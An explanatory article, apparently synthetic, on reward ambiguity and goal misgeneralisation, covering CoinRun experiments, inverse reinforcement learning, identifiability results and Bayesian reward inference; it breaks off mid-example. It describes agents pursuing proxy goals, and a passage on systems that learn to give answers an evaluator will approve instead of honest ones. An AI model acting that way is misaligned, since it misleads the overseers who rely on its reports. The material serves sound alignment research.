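# Learning several candidate reward functions from the same data

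## Why one set of training data can fit several goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function determines the reward by assigning a number to each situation or action. Designers write this function themselves or have a program learn it from examples, and they hope that high total rewards go with the behaviour they want. But a finite set of examples usually fits more than one reward function, which is called reward ambiguity. Suppose an agent earns reward for picking up a coin, and the coin always lies at the right end of the level. The agent would have had exactly the same experience if the reward were for reaching the right end. Most training methods produce one agent that acts on one interpretation of the data, and its designers may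 not learn which one until the agent encounters a level with the coin somewhere else.

Research on this problem tries to learn several candidate rewards, which are reward functions that each fit all the training data, instead of only one. The intended reward is the one the designers had in mind, and with luck it is among the candidates. The work draws on robotics and image classification as well as on AI safety, where researchers worry that an agent could become very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

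### A corridor with five cells

In a toy example, an agent moves one cell at a time along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 3 and receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the goal. That reward is multiplied by 0.9 for every step the agent takes to get there. This is called discounting, and it makes a quick route worth more than a slow one. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and its value is the discounted reward the agent can expect to collect by following it.

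In training, the coin always lies in cell 5, two steps from the start. Walking right therefore earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 whether the reward is for reaching the coin or for reaching the right end. Even a million repetitions would not distinguish the two rewards. In deployment, the coin lies in cell 1.

| Policy | Training, under "coin" | Training, under "right end" | Deployment, under "coin" | Deployment, under "right end" |
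|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk right and stay there | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Walk to the coin and stay there | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

Regret is how much less a policy earns than the best possible policy under the same reward function. If the designers intended the coin to be the goal, the agent that walks right has a regret of zero in training and 0.81 in deployment, where it earns none of the available reward. "Right end" is then a proxy reward, meaning a candidate that matches the intended reward in training and differs from it elsewhere.

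Moving the coin does not always expose the proxy. If the coin is in cell 4, an agent heading for the right end collects it on the way, earns 0.9, and has no regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended reward. Putting the coin in cell 1 or 2 makes the level distinguishing, but a tester who tried only cell 4 could wrongly conclude that the agent had learned the intended goal.

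### Rewards seen and rewards inferred

In the corridor, the agent observes the rewards directly. It received a reward of 0 in cells 3 and 4, and 1 in cell 5, which contained a coin. Every candidate reward function has to reproduce these values, which rules out any function that gives 2 for that coin. But these data don't determine the reward for a coin in another cell, or for cell 5 without a coin.

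If an observer sees no reward numbers and only watches an expert walk from cell 3 to cell 5, many more reward functions fit the data. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. A reward of 2 explains the walk as well as a reward of 1 does. So does a reward of zero everywhere, since every walk is then equally good. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) state in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* that infinitely many reward functions could explain a demonstration. Human comparisons of two outputs, a common source of training data for language models, also lack reward numbers. They show which output somebody chose, and a program has to infer the numbers.

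Much of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change any decision. In 2016, Amin and Singh distinguished this harmless ambiguity from the kind in which two rewards fit the same behaviour but call for different behaviour in some other situation. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues attribute their agent's failure to the second kind, even though the agent saw its rewards directly.

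### What happened when the coin moved

Their experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents perform on unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the agent gets a reward only for reaching the coin.

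Koch, Langosco and their co-workers trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, then placed the coin at random in spots the agent could reach. The agent still jumped and dodged competently on its way to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin, picking it up only when it happened to run into it. Its skills had carried over to the new levels, but its goal had not. The first version of the work called this an objective robustness failure, and the published version of 2022 adopted the name still used today, goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still explains the idea with this example and distinguishes it from misspecification, where the designers specify an imperfect goal. The coin example is not misspecification, because CoinRun's reward was correct throughout.

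*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure by behaviour alone. In the new setting, the agent has the abilities the intended task needs, but it fails at that task and does some other task well. The definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally or to have a desire to reach it.

The most useful numbers on the size of the effect come from a rerun in *CoinRun* by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), who trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but an untrained policy that alternates at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. This is the cell 4 effect, in which anything that travels right collects many coins in passing. Armstrong's team plausibly attributes the remaining 3.63 percentage points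 to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

Koch and colleagues tested whether moving the coin in a few training levels would fix this, placing it at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of them. As the share rose, fewer agents ran to the end without the coin. A commenter on the forum post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, read the chart as showing that 2% cut these failures to a third, and noticed that agents also died or got stuck more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described the 2% as preventing goal misgeneralisation, which seems stronger than a cut to a third. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere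 in the level.

CoinRun may have been an easy case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three grid mazes of their own and varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training kept producing agents that followed the proxy until the share reached about 10% in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third.

The corridor shows why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. If a fraction α of training runs have the coin in cell 1, an agent that always walks right earns 0.81(1 − α) on average. With α at 2%, it falls about 0.016 short of the best policy, so training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum can end with this agent. The first theorem in the same paper generalizes this for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the optimum,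 some policy that fully pursues the proxy passes as good enough. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but whether it happens depends on what kind of solution training tends to find.

Training can therefore miss the intended goal even when the data contain enough information to identify it. Shah, Varma and their co-authors describe an agent that gains reward for collecting apples and loses reward for colliding with monsters. Shields protect it from monsters but never give reward. The agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Yet every reward it had received was consistent with shields having no value in themselves.

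The same thing happens when the task involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked examples of evaluating an expression. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it still asked what 6 was.

Moving the coin during training works because the designers already know that the coin is the goal and can give the right reward wherever they put it. Neither condition holds in general. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may end in goal misgeneralisation, and applies the result to systems that learn from an evaluator's feedback. Such a system may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Being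 honest corresponds to reaching the coin, and giving the answer the evaluator will approve corresponds to reaching the right end. To separate these two goals, as moving the coin does, the designers would have to find a question that the evaluator gets wrong.

### Why one candidate wins by default

When two rules fit the training data equally well, trained agents learn one more often than the other. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest feature that fits the data.

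The clearest demonstration is a 2020 experiment by Harshay Shah and colleagues, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Each training image joined two pictures, either a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label perfectly. The networks used only the digit, and swapping the photograph for another did not change their answers. Larger networks did no better. Neither did ensembles, which are groups of models trained on the same task, usually from different random starting points, so training ten networks this way gives ten that rely on the digit. The 2026 work adds that a spectral method can get networks to use the photographs, so the bias seems to be a default that designers can override.

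Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the default in terms of file size. Treat learning as the search for the shortest complete description of the data, with total length

L(rule) + L(data given the rule).

The first term is the length of the rule's description, and the second is the length of the description of whatever the rule fails to predict. A shortcut has a small first term. A more complex feature replaces it only when there is enough data for its better predictions to shorten the second term by more than its extra length adds to the first. In tests on a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from one feature to the next as the theory predicts.

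Their theory concerns supervised learning, so applying it to rewards is an inference. If "coin" and "right end" predict every training reward equally well, the second term is the same for both, and the agent learns the shorter rule no matter how many such levels it plays. Each level with a moved coin adds a little to the second term for "right end". Once those additions exceed the extra length of "coin", the agent learns "coin" instead.

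Simplicity is one reason an agent may learn a proxy instead of the intended reward. Koch and colleagues also expect this when the proxy gives frequent signals while the intended reward is rare, or when the proxy is easier to predict. In one of their mazes, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, though it could use only half of them.

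It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will find easiest to learn. Koch's group trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It chose the star almost every time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger set of experiments with coloured shapes in mazes, and their agents generally followed shape rather than colour. Both teams used convolutional networks, the standard kind for images. Brown and Young also found that the order of training mattered, because values learnt for a first goal persisted after the agent had trained on a second. A designer therefore can't reliably predict which candidate goal an agent will learn by asking which sounds simplest.

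### A network need not have one goal

All of this talks as if training picked one goal from a list. An objection to that picture comes from a comment on a maze-solving network, a simulated mouse trained to find cheese that lay somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of the maze. "Go to the corner" does not maximise reward in that setting, because on arrival the mouse still has to find the cheese. If training put reward first and used simplicity only to break ties, the mouse should have gone reliably to the cheese. In tests it went reliably to neither the cheese nor the corner. On the commenter's reading the network had learnt several goals, each stronger in some situations than in others, and some of them would not maximise the training reward if followed alone. (Another commenter doubted that anyone holds the strict tie-breaking view, since a network that had merely memorised its data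 would then win every time.)

CoinRun gives the objection some support. The agent's network has two outputs, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimate was highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it across 950 images. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had followed the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall or turned back to it. Instead, it kept moving right and passed through all 114 times it reached the wall. The network had therefore learnt two different proxies, "be at the wall" in the critic and "move right" in the actor.

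Brown and Young's results suggest otherwise. They tested 108 agents on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, many of which the agents had never met in training, and fitted one score per object for each agent. In 89.73% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Training had not required this consistency. However, the scores describe a graded mixture of preferences for shapes and colours, some left over from an earlier stage of training, which is hard to match to any single candidate reward function.

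The objection seems right about trained policies, but the data are still ambiguous. "Coin" and "right end" both fit the corridor data, whatever a network trained on that data does. The commenter also accepts that when the cheese was always in the corner square, the mouse learnt to go to that square. We can't count on finding the candidates by watching one trained agent, since its behaviour may be a blend of them. A reward function that a system outputs separately is easier to work with, because it gives every situation a definite number that people can check. A policy trained on that reward may still not follow it.

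### Armstrong's request

Stuart Armstrong, whose team reran the CoinRun experiment, had earlier asked for a system like this and offered small cash prizes for references to existing work. He wanted a neural network that takes the CoinRun game data and produces both "reach the coin" and "go right" as reward functions. He would also have accepted two separate policies, since a researcher could put the coin in the middle of a level and watch what each policy did.

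He ruled out two easy methods. The first is to list possible rewards and use the data to eliminate those that do not fit. The second is to supply features in advance, such as the coin and the right-hand side, and have the program weight them. Either would work in CoinRun, but both require a person to do the hard part first, which is noticing that the coin and the right end are both possible goals.

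Armstrong's second example is a classifier trained on pictures of huskies and pictures of lions. It will probably learn to tell white from brown, but it could equally learn to tell one landscape from another, or one animal from the other. Armstrong wanted the algorithm to produce all of these as separate classifiers, and he suggested giving it many unlabelled pictures from which to work out what else varies. This is close to what researchers now call diversification, which means training several models to agree on the labelled data but differ on the unlabelled data.

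One safety example is an agent trained on videos of happy humans. The videos fit a reward for making real humans happy, but they also fit a reward for producing more such videos and watching them. The agent cannot choose the first reward, or ask which one was meant, unless the first is among the rewards it considers.

Asking for several reward functions that fit the data leaves open which ones to look for, a problem Armstrong listed among his research aims. Any data set fits endless reward functions that differ in trivial ways, such as "coin" and "coin, plus a small bonus for standing still in one particular unvisited spot". He wanted candidates that are simple and independent of one another, and ideally a set from which every other plausible reward could be built. The meaning of "independent" is clear enough for the coin and the right end of the level, but he had no general definition. His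 team still went on to build an agent that formed two reward hypotheses in CoinRun.

Plenty of earlier systems learn more than one reward function, but most of them start from data that differ. Chen and colleagues, for instance, studied several ways of playing table tennis. They modelled the reward behind each style i as

R⁽ⁱ⁾ = R⁽⁰⁾ + αᵢ R̃⁽ⁱ⁾,

where R⁽⁰⁾ is a task reward common to every style, R̃⁽ⁱ⁾ is the preference peculiar to one style, and αᵢ is its weight. Their method learns all the parts together and holds each style's reward close to the common one. The variety among demonstrations helps: whatever all the styles have in common is probably the task. Learning one reward per task is the same kind of exercise, with a separate body of data behind each reward. A CoinRun training set offers nothing to divide up in this way, because every level in it supports "coin" and "right end" equally.

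## Working out which rewards the data leave open

Armstrong wanted a program that produces a few good candidates. For a small enough problem, an observer can instead write down every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. In inverse reinforcement learning, this collection is called the feasible set. Ng and Russell (2000) showed how to describe it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

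### The inequalities behind a walk to the right

An expert in a corridor of three cells, numbered from left to right, always moves right. A move into a wall leaves the expert in place, so the expert stays in cell 3 after reaching it. Each step spent in a cell earns that cell's reward, R₁, R₂ or R₃, discounted by 0.9 per step as before. The observer knows the corridor and sees the moves but does not know the three rewards.

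Start with what the walk is worth from each cell. In cell 3 the expert collects R₃ forever, which adds up to R₃ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10R₃. The other values follow by working backwards:

V₃ = 10R₃

V₂ = R₂ + 0.9V₃ = R₂ + 9R₃

V₁ = R₁ + 0.9V₂ = R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 8.1R₃

A policy is optimal if no single departure from it, followed by a return to it, does better. The expert earns the current cell's reward whichever way they move, so only the destination matters:

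- In cell 3, moving right keeps the expert there and moving left leads to cell 2. Moving right is optimal if V₃ ≥ V₂, which simplifies to R₃ ≥ R₂.
- In cell 2, the choice is between cells 3 and 1. The condition V₃ ≥ V₁ becomes 1.9R₃ ≥ R₁ + 0.9R₂.
- In cell 1, the choice is between moving to cell 2 and staying put. The condition V₂ ≥ V₁ becomes 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃ ≥ R₁.

Ng and Russell's condition does the same for any finite environment. Write R for the list of rewards, γ for the discount (0.9 here), and P for the table of probabilities with which the expert's action leads from each state to each other state. The values satisfy V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. If Pₐ is the corresponding table for some other action a, the expert's policy is optimal when

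(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every such action. Each row of this expression is one inequality like those above.

In the corridor, the condition for cell 2 is redundant because it follows from the conditions for cells 1 and 3. Some very different rewards still satisfy the remaining conditions.

| Reward in cells 1, 2, 3 | A possible reading | In the feasible set? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Reach the right end | Yes |
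| −1, 0, 0 | Get away from the left end | Yes |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | The further right, the better | Yes |
| 0.8, 0, 1 | The left end is almost as good as the right | Yes |
| 0.95, 0, 1 | The left end is too good to leave | No, since 0.9 < 0.95 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Nothing matters | Yes |

The all-zero reward meets all three conditions with equality, and so does any reward that is the same in every cell. Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number gives another feasible reward, and so does adding two feasible rewards. The set of feasible rewards is therefore a cone with its point at zero, and it has infinitely many members even after the observer excludes the trivial ones.

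Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Their remedy was to pick the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. One version of the rule measures the margin by adding up how much better it is to move right than left in each of the three cells. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1, it assigns the cells −1, −1 and 1. The choice is sensible, but the expert's walk is no evidence that cells 1 and 2 are equally bad. The rule settles the ambiguity by preference, much as simplicity bias does inside a network, although here the designer can see the preference written down.

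### Estimating the set from a limited record

The calculation above assumes that the observer knows what the expert would do in every cell. Suppose instead that the expert always starts in cell 2, so the observer never sees what they do in cell 1. The observer then has to allow that the expert might stay in cell 1 if they were there. The only remaining constraints are R₃ ≥ R₂ and R₃ ≥ R₁. The reward 0.95, 0, 1, which the full record excluded, is now feasible.

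Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 that inverse reinforcement learning should estimate the whole feasible set of rewards and postpone choosing one. Bayesian methods also assign probabilities to the candidates. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) points out that most work on estimating the feasible set assumed a learner who can interact with the environment and query the expert at will. Such a learner could ask what the expert does in cell 1. Someone working from a fixed set of recordings can't, so their estimate has to reflect not knowing what the expert does there.

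More demonstrations of the same kind reduce only some of the uncertainty about the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the estimated weights falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their error measure barely counts changes in the reward that hardly affect the expert's behaviour, and doesn't count changes that have no effect on it. The result therefore guarantees fast learning only of what the demonstrations can reveal. It also requires somebody to supply the features, which is the step that Armstrong wanted to automate.

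### Different numbers, same behaviour

Some differences between rewards in the feasible set don't affect what the agent should do. Rescaling, such as doubling every reward, is one example. Adding the same number to every reward changes no decision in the corridor either, since every policy gains the same total. This no longer holds when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes in a review of inverse methods for studying how people travel. Suppose the game ends with a reward of 1 when the agent arrives in cell 3, and the designers then add 1 to the reward for every step. Walking straight there from cell 1 earns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, but staying in cell 1 forever earns 10, so the agent now does better by never reaching cell 3.

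Potential shaping is a less obvious change that also preserves the best behaviour. It starts from a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to each state. Each move then earns an additional

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Suppose the original reward in the corridor is 1 for each step spent in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, and let Φ be 0, 10 and 20 in cells 1, 2 and 3.

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
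|---|---|---|---|
| Right from 1, to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Right from 2, to 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Right from 3, staying in 3 | 1 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 | −1 |
| Left from 1, staying in 1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Left from 2, to 1 | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |
| Left from 3, to 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11 | −10 |

In the last column, the agent loses 1 at every step it spends in cell 3, so a reader would probably not guess that being there is the goal. Always moving right is still the best policy, and from cell 1 it is worth 9 + 0.9 × 8 − 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, exactly as before. It remains best because the additions cancel along any route. Each Φ(next state) gained on one step is subtracted on the following step, after discounting, which leaves only −Φ(starting state), and that is the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies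 are optimal, whatever the environment.

Two candidate rewards can look like opposites and still express the same goal, so someone inspecting a list of ten by eye might not notice that all ten are equivalent.

### What each kind of data reveals

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives a general account of which rewards the data leave open. Two reward functions belong to the same group if a data source would produce identical data under both. With unlimited data from that source, a learner can find the group that contains the true reward but cannot tell which reward in the group is the true one. This is called partial identifiability.

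A use of the reward also divides reward functions into groups. If the aim is to compute an optimal policy, two rewards belong to the same group when the same policies are optimal under both, and confusing them does no harm. The data are good enough for the use if every group of rewards that the data cannot distinguish lies within a single group for the use. Formally, if f represents the data source and g the use, f(R) = f(R′) must imply g(R) = g(R′) for every pair of rewards R and R′.

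Their theorems then say what is in the boxes.

| What the learner observes, in unlimited amounts | What remains open in that environment |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, including every equally good action | Any change that leaves the same actions best in each state |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Shaping, and changes that leave each action's average reward the same |
| The total reward of each complete run | Shaping with Φ equal to zero at the start, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |
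| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |

A noisily rational expert usually takes the best action but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer of them when they would lose more reward. Its behaviour therefore reveals more about the reward than a perfect expert's does. In the corridor, a perfect expert walks right under both 0.8, 0, 1 and 0, 0.5, 1, but a noisy expert makes mistakes at different rates under the two. In a standard model, the log-odds of choosing right over left equal the difference in value between the two moves. In cell 1, that difference is 0.09 under 0.8, 0, 1 and 0.855 under 0, 0.5, 1, so the expert would go left about 48% of the time under the first reward and 30% under the second. The error rate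 also depends on the scale of the reward, and doubling 0, 0.5, 1 would reduce the 30% to 15%.

Comparisons can also leave several reward functions open. If a person ranks three outcomes without error, the ranking fits values of 10, 9 and 0 just as well as 10, 1 and 0. The middle outcome is better than a coin flip between the other two under the first set of values, but worse under the second. So error-free rankings can be too ambiguous to identify the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. Noisy rankings don't have this problem, because the frequency of errors shows how far apart the outcomes are in value.

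Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity of most data sources does no harm to a learner who only wants the best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are the notable exception. Noisily rational behaviour also reveals how the expert would rank every pair of policies, good or bad. This is useful in practice because training rarely finds the very best policy, so the ranking of worse policies matters. These results assume unlimited data from an expert or a labeller who makes errors in exactly the pattern the learner expects, and nobody has such data for human beings.

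Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces the result on noisy behaviour to work by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch later gave a version for reinforcement learning in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If rewards depend on the state and the action, two rewards lead to the same noisy behaviour exactly when they differ by shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have extended such results from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones, which are closer to what a robot faces.

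*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games between a leader and a follower, where the follower's reward is unknown. The goal is to find a reward under which the follower would respond to the leader in about the same way, rather than to recover the exact reward. A further difficulty in games is that observing one fixed pair of policies can be insufficient even for this goal.

### When harmless ambiguity becomes harmful

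The remaining ambiguity is harmless only if the candidate reward functions agree in every situation the agent will meet.

The all-zero reward is harmful even in the corridor where the expert walked, because an agent trained on it has no reason to move right, or to move at all. An observer can exclude it by assuming that if several actions were equally good, the expert would sometimes take each of them. Since this expert never moves left, moving right must be strictly better in every cell, and each "≥" in the conditions becomes ">". Infinitely many rewards remain, but they all make walking right the only optimal policy, so an agent that finds the optimum will behave the same way in this corridor under any of them.

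The rewards 0.8, 0, 1 and 0, 0.5, 1 both survived the stricter test, but they lead to different behaviour if a door is shut between cells 2 and 3 while the agent is in cell 1. The door rules out going to cell 3, which was the best option under both rewards. Under 0.8, 0, 1, the agent should now stay where it is and earn 8 in total. Under 0, 0.5, 1, it should go to cell 2 and remain there, pushing against the door. If 0.8, 0, 1 is the intended reward and the agent has learnt the other one, it collects 0.8 before leaving cell 1 and nothing afterwards.

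CoinRun is the same kind of case, except that moving the coin makes new situations possible instead of ruling out an old one. If the description of a state includes the coin's position, the "coin" and "right end" rewards differ only in states that no training run can reach. The data leave rewards in those states open even when the learner sees the exact total reward of every run.

Changing the agent can have the same effect. The shaped reward in the table, with its −1 for each step in cell 3, is equivalent to the original only at a discount of 0.9. For a more patient agent, with a discount of 0.99, staying in cell 3 gives a total discounted reward of −100, while walking back to cell 1 and staying there gives −19.9. The best policy under the shaped reward is then to move left in every cell, but under the original reward the same agent would still move right.

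Skalse and colleagues proved that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change in a new environment, then for any average reward you choose, some reward function that fits the old data perfectly gives the action that average in the new environment. Suppose a jump lands on a platform half the time and in a pit the other half. A reward of 1 for the platform and −1 for the pit averages zero, and so does the reverse. An expert's behaviour depends only on the average, so an observer can't tell which outcome the expert prefers. If a robot that inherits the reward reaches the platform 90% of the time, the average becomes 0.8 under the first reward and −0.8 under the second. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of a move. If the reward depends only on the state, as in the three-cell corridor, this ambiguity disappears, though the example with the door shows that others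 remain.

Adding an assumption can make the reward unique, but it doesn't provide evidence that the reward is right. Econometricians usually assume that the reward for one action in each state is known, typically zero, and Kang proves that noisy behaviour then determines everything else. He calls this assumption a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. It is harmless while the environment stays the same, but can lead to worse behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose that the true reward is 1 for each step in cell 3, and that an observer sets the reward for moving left to zero everywhere. The recovered reward is then 0.9 for pressing "right" in cell 2 or 3, and zero for anything else. An agent trained on this reward behaves optimally in the original corridor. If the two controls in cell 3 are swapped, so that pressing "right" leads back to cell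 2, the agent moves back and forth between the two cells because it keeps pressing "right". Starting from cell 3, it earns 5.26 of the true reward, when it could have earned 10 by staying there.

Some methods try to separate the part of the reward that is shaping from the part that will carry over to new environments. Kang examines the best-known one, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and finds that the separation works only under four conditions: the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact solution. Watching the expert in several different environments can also narrow the set of candidate rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee that the learned reward transfers,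 even if it is not fully identified. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose the environments.

### What a person wants and how well they plan

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how the expert's behaviour follows from their reward, whether the expert acts perfectly or makes errors in a known pattern. But people have biases, bad habits and false beliefs, and an observer who does not know what these are must infer both them and the reward from the same record of behaviour.

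Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits the data if p(R) is the observed policy. They show that any reward function at all can be part of such a pair. For a person who always walks right, three of the explanations are:

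- The person wants nothing and would walk right whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each step to the right, and always takes the action with the largest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for each step to the right, and always takes the action with the smallest immediate reward.

Watching the same person in more environments does not remove this ambiguity, because each explanation can also account for what the person does there. If the reward could be anything, every policy an assistant might adopt has a regret of at least half the worst possible under some reward. This is not surprising by itself, as the paper acknowledges, because nothing follows from any data set without assumptions. The paper's interesting claim is that preferring simple explanations, the natural response, doesn't help.

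The argument measures the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Given any planner and reward that together fit the data, including the correct pair, a short program can apply the planner to the reward and work out what the person does in every situation. Another short program can turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations above, so each of them is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits. Similarly, replacing R with −R, and the planner with one that flips the sign of its input before planning, leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description hardly any longer, but it reverses what the person is taken to like and dislike.

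These steps appear sound, but they show only that the explanations are close in length, and even a small difference can matter. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every additional bit of length, so if the sign-flipped explanation needed 20 more bits, the sensible one would be about a million times more probable. Whether it needs 20 more bits or none depends on the programming language, and "take the largest" is usually no shorter to write than "take the smallest". Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this dependence. One could invent a language in which the correct pair is the single symbol 0, and their results assume a "reasonable" language in which the conversions are short.

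They also make the stronger conjecture, supported by examples, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the odd ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A full account of a person's biases would have to include, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that the explanation contains information that the behaviour does not. The conjecture is plausible but far from certain. The shortest way to describe everything a person does may well be to describe what they want and how they go wrong, in which case the sensible explanation would be about as long as the odd ones. Even then, simplicity would not reliably pick out what the person wants.

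People manage to guess one another's wishes, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake, and that a machine would need some of these assumptions too. Optimality and noisy rationality are crude assumptions of this kind.

A crude assumption about behaviour can exclude the true reward as well as leave the set too large. Suppose the person in the corridor wants only to reach cell 3, so the true reward is 0, 0, 1, but has a habit of moving left whenever they are in cell 1. An observer who assumes this behaviour is optimal reverses the condition for cell 1, which becomes R₁ ≥ 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃. The true reward fails this condition, since 0 is less than 0.9, so it is no longer among the candidates, and more recordings of the same habit will not restore it.

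Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild departures from the assumed model of the expert can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. One remedy is to learn from data how people plan. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they cite a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps, which ran into significant practical difficulties. An agent that receives its rewards directly, as in CoinRun, needs no assumption about how well anyone plans, but its data still leave open which reward applies in unfamiliar situations.

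## Giving probabilities to the candidate rewards

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives each candidate reward a probability. A feasible set only separates rewards that fit the behaviour from those that don't. It doesn't distinguish more plausible rewards from less plausible ones within the set, and a single mistake by the expert can rule out the correct reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that probabilities are appropriate because behaviour usually carries too little information to identify a single reward.

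### From prior to posterior

The observer begins with a prior, which is the probability of each candidate reward before any behaviour comes in. The likelihood of a candidate is how probable the observed behaviour would be if the expert had that reward. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior:

P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) × P(R) / P(behaviour).

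For the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir use a noisily rational expert, who chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(α Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the value, under reward R, of taking action a and then acting optimally. The number α represents how reliable the observer thinks the expert is. The expert acts at random when α = 0 and almost never errs when α is very high. The expert's policy doesn't change over time, so the likelihood of a whole record is the product of the likelihoods of its steps.

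In the same corridor of five cells, the expert starts in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 5. The candidates are "coin", "right end" and "left end", each with a prior of one third, and α is 10. The expert walks right twice.

| | "Coin" | "Right end" | "Left end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of moving right from cell 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| Value of moving left from cell 3 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
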